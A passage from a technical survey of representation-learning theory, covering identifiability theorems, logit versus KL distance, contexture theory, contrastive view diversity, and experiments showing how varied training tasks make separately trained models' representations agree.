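### Diversity by degrees

The logit distance must be small compared with μ, not just small in absolute terms. For example, suppose three answers have true log-odds against the first of 0, t and 2t + s, where t and s vary independently across inputs with variances 1 and v. If v is zero, the data are narrow, as in the previous section's example, where one model's second coordinate could be completely free.

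Suppose model A gives the correct log-odds and has the embedding (t, 2t + s). Model B always assigns the third answer log-odds of 2t, and the second coordinate of its embedding is unrelated to the answers. If v = 0.01, the squared logit distance between the models is about 0.0067, but their mean CCA is 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem because μ is about 0.0017, which makes the lower bound negative.

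If v = 1, μ rises to about 0.13. A width-2 model whose squared logit distance from model A is still 0.0067 must now have a mean CCA of at least 0.97. This minimum doesn't apply to model B, because its squared distance has risen to 0.67.

The diversity condition in the exact theorem either holds or fails, but Nielsen and colleagues remark that the eigenvalues can be used to quantify it. Treating μ as a graded measure of diversity in the training contexts goes further, and is an interpretation rather than part of the theorem. For a model that predicts accurately, the logits are close to the true log-odds, so μ mostly reflects how strongly the data vary in their weakest direction. It then plays a similar role to the smallest singular value in Lyu and Fu's error bound for nonlinear ICA. For a poor model, μ may reflect the model more than the data. The size of μ is also meaningful only relative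 to d², since doubling all the logits of both models quadruples both quantities.

One weak direction doesn't necessarily prevent the models from agreeing in the others. If nine of ten eigenvalues are large compared with d² and the tenth is almost zero, the inequality with separate eigenvalues still forces nine correlations to be close to 1. This inequality is probably the relevant one for wide language models, whose representations are likely to vary very little along their weakest direction. It also allows the two models to have different widths.

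### Why a low loss gives no practical guarantee

Since training lowers the KL divergence, the guarantee would be most useful if a small KL divergence implied a small logit distance. The implication always holds in the other direction, because d² is at least twice the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues prove a converse for models that give every answer a probability of at least τ, where τ is below 1/3:

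d² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL.

For a classifier whose probabilities never fall below 1%, the factor in brackets is already about 8,500. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000. The logarithm of that number is −10.82, so the factor is

4 × 117 × 50,000 ≈ 23 million.

The KL divergence between two language models would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee that d² is below 1. The real threshold is even lower, because this figure assumes that the smallest probability is 1/50,000, which is true only if all tokens are equally likely. If some token has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion.

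If two models give an unlikely answer probabilities of 2/50,000 and 1/50,000, the logarithms of those probabilities differ by 0.69, but the KL divergence between the models can still be less than 0.00003. Nielsen and colleagues use this example to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, apart from the logarithmic term. Switching to a symmetric version of the KL divergence does not help.

Representations can still match when the theory does not guarantee it. Separately trained models often match well up to a linear map, as the GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues suggested. A low loss and a large vocabulary do not explain this agreement on their own, so the architecture or the course of training must also contribute. Nielsen and colleagues mention the early phase of training as one possible source.

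### Copying a teacher

Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a trained teacher's outputs, is one way to compare the two measures. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise the logit distance, using either squared or absolute differences. They averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

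The experiments used three data sets. The first was an artificial problem with seven classes, and the models used two-dimensional embeddings. The second was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, with 50-dimensional embeddings. The third was SUB, which has 33 classes of generated bird pictures, with 10-dimensional embeddings.

| Data set | What the student matched | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Dissimilarity |
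|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Probabilities (KL) | 0.999 | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| Artificial | Logits, absolute | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| Artificial | Logits, squared | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 0.480 | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits, absolute | 0.492 | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits, squared | 0.493 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
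| SUB | Logits, absolute | 0.92 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| SUB | Logits, squared | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The dissimilarity in the last column is a stricter measure than CCA. A mean CCA of 1 requires only that some linear map relates the embeddings. The dissimilarity applies the specific matrix from the exact theorem to the student's embeddings and measures the remaining error, averaged over all choices of M + 1 answers. If every such choice gives independent differences of unembeddings, the dissimilarity is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions. Its size depends on the scale of the embeddings, so values are comparable only within the same data set.

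The students have almost the same label accuracy, but their representations differ greatly. This difference also had a practical effect on SUB, where each picture has an annotated attribute, such as the colour of the bird's crest. A linear readout from the teacher's embedding identified these attributes with an accuracy of 0.92. The accuracy was 0.75 and 0.72 for the students that matched logits, but only 0.06 for those that matched probabilities. Guessing would give 0.03. The students that matched logits presumably learned about the attributes from the scores of unlikely classes, which have little effect on the KL divergence.

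These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect it describes. On the artificial data and on SUB, the students that matched logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise that divergence. The second group had therefore not reached the minimum of its loss, and some of the gap may come from slower optimisation. A clean test would compare students with equal KL divergence.

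Matching the logits also has a drawback when the teacher's scores for unlikely answers are mostly noise, because the student learns the noise too. None of these experiments involved language models, which have many more unlikely answers.

### Layers before the last

The bounds on logit distance apply only to the embedding just before the output. For earlier layers, the main result is the theorem of Nelson and colleagues from the previous section, in which L limits how much the later layers distort distances. The theorem assumes equal outputs, which holds, for example, when networks fully minimise squared error, because the best possible output for each input is its average target.

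If L is zero, two inputs are as far apart in the inner layer as they are in the output. Since both runs have the same outputs, the distances in their inner layers also match. Two sets of points with the same distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. When L is positive, the distances match only approximately, which produces the term √(2L + L²) in the error bound. Here 2L + L² equals (1 + L)² − 1, the relative change in a squared distance when the distance grows by a factor of 1 + L.

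The theorem replaces a condition on the variety of outputs with a condition on the network. It does not cover runs whose outputs are only nearly equal, but the reasoning should tolerate small differences, because if no output differs by more than δ between runs, the distance between two outputs changes by at most 2δ. Nearly certain classifiers are a harder case because their probabilities barely respond to changes in the embedding, which makes L very large if the outputs are probabilities. The KL counterexample relies on the same weakness.

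Nelson and colleagues tested the role of L with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on pictures of handwritten digits. They controlled the distortion through a setting α of the activation function. With three layers in the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, 1 + L is at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1 and 8 for α = 0.5. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts and fitted the best rotation, reflection and shift between the two compressed representations. The remaining error fell as the distortion fell, as the theory predicts. But a larger α also makes the problem simpler, since the whole network is linear at α = 1, and this may partly explain the better agreement.

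Large pretrained models provide a less controlled test, since nobody set their distortion in advance. Besides the Pythia and ResNet models, Nelson and colleagues compared two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. After the best rotation and rescaling, the remaining error for the two pairs was 0.109 and 0.104 of the width of the representation space. With a general linear map, it fell to 0.036 and 0.048. Much of the mismatch left after rotation is therefore a systematic stretching of some directions, which counts as error under a theorem about nearly preserved distances.

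Linear ICA can remove part of the rotation without comparing the two models. Nelson and colleagues applied it to each model separately, then matched only the order and signs of the resulting coordinates. For the masked autoencoders, this achieved 59% and 38% of the improvement that the best rotation gives over simply reordering the original coordinates. It achieved 40% for the ResNet-18 pair and 25% for the Pythia-160M pair.

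## Which features a set of contexts fixes and what it leaves to the architecture

A model with few coordinates cannot represent everything about its inputs. According to the theory Zhai and colleagues present in *Contextures*, training keeps the features most strongly associated with the context, provided the model is flexible enough and training reaches the optimum.

### The leading functions of a context

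Inputs and contexts have a joint distribution, which defines an operator T. It turns a function g of the context into a function of the input, namely the value of g to expect for that input:

(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | x].

Like a matrix, T has singular values and singular functions. These are the correlations and functions that CCA would find between inputs and contexts if it could use arbitrary functions instead of weighted sums. The singular values s₁, s₂, … lie between 0 and 1 and are listed from largest to smallest, excluding the one for constant functions, which contain no information.

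Suppose there are four equally common pictures, and the context of each picture is a word from the web page where it appears. The table gives the probability of each word.

| Picture | "purr" | "bark" | "parking" | "cargo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let g be 1 for the two animal words and −1 for the two vehicle words. Its expected value is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the cat, 0.6 for the dog, and −0.6 for the car and the truck. So T multiplies (1, 1, −1, −1) by 0.6, and animal against vehicle is a singular function with value 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for cat against dog, (1, −1, 0, 0), and 0.2 for car against truck, (0, 0, 1, −1). Four pictures have at most three uncorrelated functions besides the constant, so there are no others. Animal against vehicle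 is the leading function because it has the largest value of the three.

Suppose a model of width 1 predicts the words from its single coordinate, with a linear output layer and squared-error loss. Its best predictions are 0.4 for each word of the right kind and 0.1 for each of the others, so it treats the cat and the dog alike. A second coordinate would separate the cat from the dog, but the model would still treat the car and the truck alike. This is because a model of width d can reproduce only a table of rank at most d (apart from the constant), and the best such table keeps the d largest singular values, as in principal component analysis.

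The loss does not depend on how the model arranges these functions among its coordinates. Zhai and colleagues therefore say that a model of width d "learns the contexture" if its coordinates span the same space as the top d singular functions. They prove that this happens at the optimum for certain contrastive and graph-based methods, and for classification with squared error if the loss gives small classes extra weight. Regression and denoising autoencoders learn the leading functions of a related operator, in which the loss weights some contexts more than others. Two models trained on the same contexts with different losses may therefore learn different features.

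These theorems do not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The softmax theorems concern the logarithms of probabilities, whereas T concerns the probabilities themselves, so the features may differ between the two theories.

### What this implies for agreement

If two models of width d both learn the contexture of the same context, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this is why large models learn similar representations. As models grow, they can approximate more functions, so their representations come closer to spanning the same space.

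However, s_d must be larger than s_{d+1}. If the distinctions between cat and dog and between car and truck both had a singular value of 0.3, a model of width 2 could learn either one, or a mixture of the two, alongside the first function, so two perfect models could differ. *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) aims to recover the top functions individually and in order, instead of only their span. If the singular values all differ, this would determine each coordinate up to sign and scale.

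Models trained with different contexts agree only where their leading functions coincide. Suppose a second model sees the same four pictures, but its context is their colour, with the cat and car red and the dog and truck grey. Its leading function is (1, −1, 1, −1), which is uncorrelated with the function that separates animals from vehicles. At width 1, the two models therefore have no feature in common. At width 2, the colour model has a spare coordinate, which could contain anything.

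If half of the examples instead come with a word and half with a colour, the two leading functions are colour (almost exactly) and animal against vehicle, with singular values of about 0.74 and 0.42. Models of width 2 trained on this mixture would agree on both, but they would no longer have room for cat against dog. More varied contexts make more features worth representing, but a model of fixed width still represents only the leading ones.

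Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence of large models to an underlying reality that all of them represent. Zhai and colleagues object that people design the contexts, which makes the shared representation more subjective. In the example, neither words nor colours are closer to reality.

### How closely a trained network approaches the span

Zhai and colleagues tested the theory on a table of eight measurements for each of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish. The context of each animal was one of its 30 nearest neighbours, chosen at random. Because the data set is small, they could compute the top 128 singular functions exactly. They then trained neural networks of different sizes with a non-contrastive method and compared the learned representations with the exact functions, averaging over 15 random starts for each size.

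For the best sizes, the CCA score, here the average of the squared correlations, reached about 0.9. The experiment did not compare runs directly, but two runs that each score 0.9 against the exact functions must, by geometry, score at least 0.6 against each other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score exceeded 0.8. Zhai and colleagues contrast this with the values below 0.2 that Huh and colleagues usually found, but the results are not directly comparable because Zhai and colleagues first rescaled both representations to have equal variance in every direction.

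With three hidden layers, agreement rose with width up to 512 neurons per layer and then declined. A wider network can represent every function that a narrower one can, so Zhai and colleagues suspect the wider networks were harder to train in the same number of steps.

Another experiment by Zhai and colleagues hints at an effect of the architecture. On three data sets, they used a trained network with 20,000 hidden neurons to estimate the singular values. The estimates fell off faster than the true values, even with all the data. They suggest that the network had learned a mixture of the context and its own inductive bias, but they also mention imperfect optimisation as a possible cause.

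### Contexts that are too weak or too strong

If the context is independent of the input, every singular value is zero and there is nothing to learn. If the context is a copy of the input, every singular value is 1, so all functions of the input rank equally. In both cases the context does not favor one set of d features over another, so the architecture and the training method determine which features the model learns.

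Zhai and colleagues study usefulness rather than agreement, but they also conclude that a moderate association is best. When the association is strong, the singular values decline slowly, so a representation needs many coordinates, some of which may be jagged functions that are hard to learn. They varied the strength of two kinds of context on 28 data sets and measured how well a linear readout could predict a separate target. On most data sets, the error was highest at the weakest and strongest settings.

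There were exceptions. On the abalone data, the weakest of three contexts gave the lowest error, because the target depended mostly on the top five functions. On images of handwritten digits, the strongest context was best, because the target was spread over many functions.

They also devised a score that rates a context from its singular values alone. The score's correlation with the actual error had a median of 0.59 across the data sets, but ranged from −0.35 to 0.94. One reason the score sometimes fails is that singular values measure how strongly a context favours its leading functions but don't identify those functions. The word and colour contexts could have identical singular values and still lead to unrelated representations.

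### When views reveal the whole input

In contrastive learning, the contexts are often views of the same input, such as two random crops of a photograph, and the model must tell them apart from views of other inputs. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example in which these contexts are too strong.

Each input is a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1, and a later classification task depends only on the first few. A view leaves those few unchanged and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. Although this changes only the irrelevant numbers, their signs stay the same, so a single view is enough to reconstruct the whole input. Views of different inputs therefore never coincide, every singular value is 1, and the contexts do not favour the relevant numbers over the others.

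| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, favourable | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, unfavourable | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed representations both minimise the loss, but one allows perfect classification and the other only chance accuracy. Among the trained models, the linear map has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy. It cannot represent the complicated functions that would lower the loss without helping the task. Even weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the multilayer network's accuracy by 15 points at almost the same loss.

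Saunshi and colleagues conclude that no guarantee based only on the views and the loss can explain success in such cases. Such a guarantee can't explain agreement between runs either, because two models could both reach the lowest possible loss while each learns a different one of the two constructed representations.

### The contrastive diversity condition

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) ask when contrastive learning recovers the distances between hidden factors. They assume that the factors form a vector z drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and that different values of z produce different observations. The model maps the observation produced by z to a representation h(z), also of length 1. It recovers the distances if h is a rotation or reflection of the sphere.

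The contrastive diversity condition requires that, for almost every z, the related view z̃ has a positive probability of falling in any region of the hidden space that contains inputs with positive probability. This condition concerns how the views are generated, whereas the softmax diversity condition concerns a model's embeddings and unembeddings.

A von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), satisfies the condition because it makes no view impossible. With unlimited data and many unrelated views for comparison, minimising the usual contrastive loss means matching this density with the model's own, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). The constant τ is called the temperature. Suppose κ = 1/τ, as in the experiments. A perfect match is then possible, and taking logarithms gives

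h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃ + c(z)

for almost all pairs. Because z̃ can be anywhere, z·z̃ comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. The left side is an inner product of vectors of length 1, so it cannot leave this range either, and c(z) must be zero. The representation therefore preserves all inner products, and hence all distances, which only rotations and reflections of the sphere do. Any two models that reach the optimum then agree up to a rotation or reflection.

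The condition requires only that the probabilities be positive, however small. If κ is large, almost every view lies very close to the original. The theorem still applies, but a realistic training set might not contain any distant pairs.

### How restricted views reward distortion

Real views usually leave something unchanged. For example, adjusting the colours of a photograph does not alter the shapes in it. On a globe, this corresponds to views that can move only along their own circle of latitude.

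Zaliaduonis and colleagues write z = (u, v), where u is the fixed part and v the part that varies, and consider the map

h_λ(u, v) = (u, λv) / ‖(u, λv)‖, with λ slightly below 1.

On the globe, this pushes every point a little towards the nearer pole. A point at 45 degrees north and a related view a quarter of the way around the same circle of latitude have an inner product of 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the inner product rises to 0.5/0.905, or about 0.55, so the views are closer together.

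The loss rewards closeness between related views and penalises crowding among all inputs. A small distortion increases closeness in proportion to 1 − λ but leaves the crowding penalty unchanged to first order, because the penalty's slope is zero at the true map. A slightly distorted map therefore has a lower loss than the true map and its rotations and reflections, which all have the same loss. A more flexible network does not help, because it can only get closer to the distorted optimum.

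The experiments used five ways of generating observations from a three-dimensional hidden vector. One set of models were general-purpose multilayer networks, and the other were encoders designed to reverse the particular generating process. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the true factors that a linear function of the representation explains.

| Generating process | General network, unrestricted views | General network, one coordinate fixed | Matched encoder, one coordinate fixed |
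|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged factors | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | – |

General networks recovered the factors almost perfectly when views were unrestricted, but they usually failed when one coordinate was fixed, even if the observations were the factors themselves. In that simplest case, the general network reached a lower loss (5.71) than the matched encoder that recovered the factors (6.05 or 6.06), so the failures were not due to poor optimisation.

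The lowest possible loss in this set-up is about 5.70, which a representation reaches when related views always map to the same point and the inputs as a whole cover the sphere evenly. The general network almost reached this loss, presumably by spreading the fixed coordinate over the whole sphere and ignoring the position along the circle. In contexture theory, every function of the fixed coordinate has a singular value of 1, and there are more than enough of these functions to fill the representation's dimensions.

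A test in ten dimensions supports this interpretation. When the observations were a linear map of the factors, fixing a single coordinate reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02. If R² had fallen in proportion to what the views left out, it would have stayed near 0.9.

The matched encoders show that architecture can make up for missing variety, but they had a large advantage because they were built to match the process that generated the data. When the observations are a linear map of the factors, the matched encoder is a linear map followed by rescaling to length 1, so it can produce little other than a nearly linear function of the factors. Nobody knows the process that generates natural images well enough to build such an encoder for them.

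### Why a corrected loss is not enough

The distortion lowers the loss because the loss compares a view with inputs from the whole sphere, although related views come only from one circle. Zaliaduonis and colleagues correct the mismatch by drawing the comparison views from the same circle. Every rotation and reflection then minimizes the loss.

Other maps have the same corrected loss as the true globe. Cutting the globe into thin rings along its circles of latitude and turning each ring by a different angle changes the distances between points on different rings, but not the distances within each ring. The corrected loss depends only on distances within rings, so the twisted globe has exactly the same loss as the true one. The corrected loss therefore allows the true geometry, but something else has to rule out the alternatives.

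In the experiments, general networks trained with the corrected loss had an R² of 0.60 to 0.65 for all five processes, close to the two thirds expected of a model that recovers the two varying coordinates but not the fixed one. The correction even lowered the R² of the matched encoders, to between 0.57 and 0.71. These results make sense because comparisons within a circle do little to make a model represent which circle a point is on.

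Drawing only some of the comparison views from the same circle often worked better than drawing all of them from it. When 30% came from the same circle, the matched encoders for the two simplest processes had an R² of 1.00. At 50%, the general network reached 0.82 on the spiral. Applying the method exactly would require knowing which factors the views leave unchanged. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using other views of the same image as a substitute, but they regard the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

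### Architecture and views on natural images

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained three architectures of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 has built-in assumptions about images, for example that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The vision Transformer, which divides the image into patches, has weaker assumptions of this kind. The plain multilayer network treats the image as a list of numbers. They made the views using random crops alone, other changes such as colour shifts, flips and blurring, or both.

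A linear readout of the object class was most accurate with all the changes together. The ResNet did best and the plain network worst under every set of views, and the gap between them was much larger without crops. For the plain network, crops alone worked about as well as all the changes together.

These results fit the idea that architecture matters more when views are restricted, but they are indirect evidence. The hidden factors in CIFAR-10 are unknown, so the experiment measured how useful the representations were for classification rather than how well they recovered those factors. Crops may also be especially useful for recognising objects, for reasons unrelated to how much of the hidden space they reach.

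The experiment did not compare separately trained models with one another either. If architecture determines which solution a model learns when the contexts allow several, two ResNets might learn the same representation where a ResNet and a Transformer would not. Varied contexts can in principle lead models with different architectures to the same solution, but an architectural bias can do this only for models that share it.

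### What identifiability theory leaves out

The theorems about context diversity describe models that minimise the loss exactly, so they cannot explain which of several minimisers training will find. Reizinger and colleagues argue in their position paper that the theory must account for the architecture, finite data and how optimisation proceeds. They call the extended theory Singular Identifiability Theory, by analogy with singular learning theory, which adapted statistical learning theory to neural networks. So far it is a research programme rather than a set of results.

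Lyu and Fu's error bound is considered one of the few results for finite samples. Batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, also matters in contrastive learning, but no identifiability theorem explains its effect. The assumptions about views are unrealistic. A von Mises–Fisher distribution treats all directions alike, so it cannot describe a large crop, which may remove one object and leave another untouched.

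Their concern about optimisation is that the loss can level off very close to its minimum while the representation is still poor. In grokking, for instance, the training loss stops improving long before the network finds a solution that works on new data. A theory that considers only the final optimum cannot predict how long a network will take to find such a solution, or whether it will find one from a given starting point.

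Networks reportedly sometimes learn hidden factors that no theorem guarantees they will learn, if the representation is large enough and training is long enough. One example may be the ResNet-18 that kept the position of objects in dSprites, although its labels gave only their shape.

The examples by Saunshi and Zaliaduonis support including architecture in the theory, because either the loss alone could not separate good representations from bad ones or the bad ones had a lower loss. But Reizinger and colleagues also cite evidence that the choice of views matters more for classifying ImageNet pictures than the choice of self-supervised method, and that many other design choices make little difference. A theory extended to include architecture would therefore have to explain why design choices sometimes decide the outcome but often hardly matter.

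Testing this would require large image collections with known hidden factors, which Reizinger and colleagues suggest producing with computer graphics. Accuracy on ImageNet classes is a poor substitute because a model that also represents the orientation of objects scores no higher if orientation is irrelevant to the class. Some methods that capture more factors even score slightly lower.

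## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

When each context is a whole training task, the data explanation becomes what Huh and colleagues call the multitask scaling hypothesis. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn many tasks should have fewer ways to differ. They treat each training example as a further constraint and next-word prediction as a mixture of many tasks. They limit the claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. Systems built for a single task, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may have little in common.

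### From fewer solutions to similar solutions

The idea has an earlier form in neuroscience. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) asked when a trained network should resemble a brain. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Their contravariance principle is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into 1,000 classes than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Two tasks together are harder in this sense than either one alone, so the multitask hypothesis is a special case of this principle.

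Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, which is true of the number of solutions but not of their similarity. If an extra task rules out only solutions that resemble one another, the remaining ones are on average further apart. Two networks may also learn the same solution to an easy task because their architecture favours it. If two models learn entirely different tasks, neither model's set of solutions contains the other's, so the subset argument does not apply.

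Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about a network's inner layers. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of neurons that must act nonlinearly in that layer for a network to solve the task. Adding a task can raise m but not lower it.

The proof is easiest to picture for neurons that output max(z, 0), a common type called ReLU. Each one puts a bend in the network's function where z = 0, and a linear map with a shift cannot remove a bend. If two networks match up to such maps in two successive layers, their bends must be in the same places, so every neuron that the task needs has a counterpart in the other network, up to scale. If the task needs m of a layer's d neurons, at least a share m/d of the layer must match. For a task that needs 60 neurons, the guaranteed share is 60% in a layer of 100, but only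 6% in a layer of 1,000.

A second theorem assumes a match only at the last layer, which the softmax theorem could establish, and extends it backwards layer by layer. The networks must be minimal, meaning they have no redundant neurons, and the theorem can fail for a set of weights with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and training meet these conditions. Large networks usually have many more neurons than they need, so I don't expect the theorem to explain much of their agreement.

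### Tasks that span the hidden space

A simpler condition applies when every task is a weighted sum of hidden coordinates. Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations*, assume that task e asks for w_e·z, where z has k coordinates and w_e contains the task's weights. If the weight vectors of k tasks form an invertible matrix W, any model of width k with the same predictions satisfies

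Wᵀz = Ŵᵀẑ,

where the hats mark the model's own weights and representation. Multiplying by the inverse of Wᵀ shows that ẑ equals z up to an invertible linear map, provided the inputs vary in all k directions. The steps are those of the softmax theorem, but there is no denominator to cancel, so k tasks are enough instead of k + 1 outputs.

For example, let the hidden coordinates of a city be x (east) and y (north). One model learns to predict x + y and x − y, and another learns 2x + y and y. Each pair of tasks spans the plane, so both models recover the coordinates up to a linear transformation. Their representations therefore agree in the same sense, even though the models share no task. If the first model had learned x + y and 3x + 3y instead, both tasks would depend only on x + y, and the second coordinate of its representation could contain anything. Once two tasks span the plane, a third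 adds no constraint of this kind.

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) reaches a stronger conclusion from the same number of tasks. If training also forces the learned coordinates to be independent, k tasks identify k factors up to order and scale. An invertibility assumption again excludes redundant tasks.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that tasks with yes-or-no answers can be enough to recover a hidden position if the observations are noisy. Knowing only that a city is east of some line does not tell us where it is. With noisy observations, however, an ideal model answers with a probability, which depends on how far its estimate of the position is from the line. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would not reveal the distance. Suppose the noise leaves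 the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the task is to say whether x exceeds 0.2. A probability of 0.84 means that the estimate is one standard deviation beyond the line, at x = 0.3. A second line in another direction gives the other coordinate. With D hidden coordinates, the theorem requires at least D tasks whose boundaries face in linearly independent directions.

Vafidis and colleagues also trained recurrent networks and GPT-2-style Transformers on such tasks. Both represented the hidden factors linearly once there were at least as many tasks as factors.

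Layne and colleagues varied how much the training tasks differed while keeping the numbers of tasks and samples fixed. They simulated five hidden factors and more than 250 environments, which were arranged in a family tree and had 3,000 samples each. The environments differed only in the weights that linked the factors to the target. When all the environments had the same weights, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.52. When each environment differed from its parent in one weight, the correlation rose to 0.98.

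The correlation fell again when more weights changed at each step, because the method penalizes every changed weight, and this penalty identifies the true factors only if few weights change at a time. The experiment is good evidence that many identical tasks cannot replace varied ones, but the score of 0.98 depends on a training method that ordinary networks do not use.

### Seven tasks on one map

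Park compared separately trained models directly, using tasks that are not linear in the hidden coordinates. The models are six-layer Transformers with a width of 128 that process questions character by character. They are given random codes for the 5,075 cities but never the cities' coordinates.

| Task | Cities per question | Answer | Representation when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | Number | Threads |
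| Triangle area | 3 | Number | Arcs |
| Angle | 3 | Degrees | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass direction | 2 | One of eight directions | Separate regional clusters |
| Inside a polygon | 1 plus the corners | True or false | Diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Several | Number | Often a sheet |
| Crossing of two line segments | 4 | True or false | None, since training failed |

The last column describes the cities' representations after Park projected them onto their directions of largest variance. Linear readouts could recover the cities' coordinates for all six tasks that trained successfully, so the visible differences are largely in how the networks arrange the map and what else they store. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and it also varied considerably between runs on the same task.

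Training on two tasks at once made the representations much more alike. CKA was always above 0.84 between models trained on different task pairs, and at least 0.89 between runs on the same pair. The most relevant comparisons are between models that share no task, with 105 among the two-task models and 70 among the three-task models. Their average CKA rose substantially from one task to two, then levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, while in layer 3 it was still rising at three tasks. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map, visible without a trained readout.

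Stretching a representation along some directions lowers CKA, so two models can score 0.85 even when a linear transformation converts one's representation exactly into the other's. For example, suppose both models represent only the map's two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance in the first model. Doubling one coordinate in the second model gives a CKA of 5/√34, or about 0.86. The plateau could therefore come from leftover stretching or from information that only one model stores, and CKA cannot distinguish these cases. Yamins and Nayebi point out that redundancy can also lower CKA, because copying some neurons changes it without adding information.

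The number of constraints the tasks impose does not fully explain why a second task helps. The distances between all pairs of cities already determine a flat map up to rotation, reflection and shift. Yet of the six tasks, distance produced the most unusual representations, and it later disrupted Park's fine-tuning experiments. A single task does not determine how the network stores the coordinates, because later layers can undo almost any invertible transformation of them. Flexible enough layers could do the same for two tasks, so some of the added agreement must come from which of the possible solutions training reaches. Gradient descent may more easily find a layout that suits two calculations when that layout is close to the plain map.

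### A task that trains only in company

The crossing task is an extreme case of this effect on training. When it was trained alone, accuracy stayed near chance and the coordinates never became readable, but it trained successfully alongside any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task provides coordinates that the crossing task can use. The single-task CKA average excludes crossing, so this failure does not inflate the reported rise in CKA.

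Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse a related effect mathematically in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Their simplified Transformer has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They compare training on rules from several groups, each with its own directions plus some common to all groups, with training on rules from a single group that covers the same directions overall. With several groups, the early phase in which the loss barely falls was shorter. The model learned the common directions first, then quickly learned the rest. A similar process might explain the crossing task, since all seven city tasks depend on the same map.

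Kwon and colleagues also found that the trained model could handle new rules anywhere within the span of its training rules. Outside the span, its error grew with the angle between the new rule and the span. The linear theorem has the same span condition, but it concerns agreement between models rather than performance on new tasks.

### Integers and permutations

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, extended the range to 16 tasks. Their first world, IntWorld, contains tasks on whole numbers, such as addition, greatest common divisors and reversing digits. The second, PermWorld, contains 32 properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. One property is the number of descents, places where a smaller number immediately follows a larger one. The permutation [3, 1, 4, 2] has two. Meng and colleagues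 trained four-layer Transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and then fitted linear readouts for tasks not in the training set.

For integers, these readouts explained 0.200 of the variance after training on one task and 0.371 after 16. For permutations, the figures were 0.207, 0.259, 0.272, 0.308 and 0.301 as the number of tasks increased from one to 16. A readout from an untrained Transformer reached 0.215, so training on one task was no better than no training, and the gain from 16 tasks was modest. In simpler networks without attention, the scores for integers showed no such trend.

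These scores measure how much information a representation contains, not whether two models agree. Two models could each learn more about permutations and still represent it differently. To compare models directly, Meng and colleagues trained 48 models, each on one of 16 properties, with three random starts per property. Eight pairs of properties had a known mathematical relation. The mean CKA was 0.1375 for related pairs and 0.0903 for the others. Shuffling the property labels produced a gap at least this large only 1.5% of the time.

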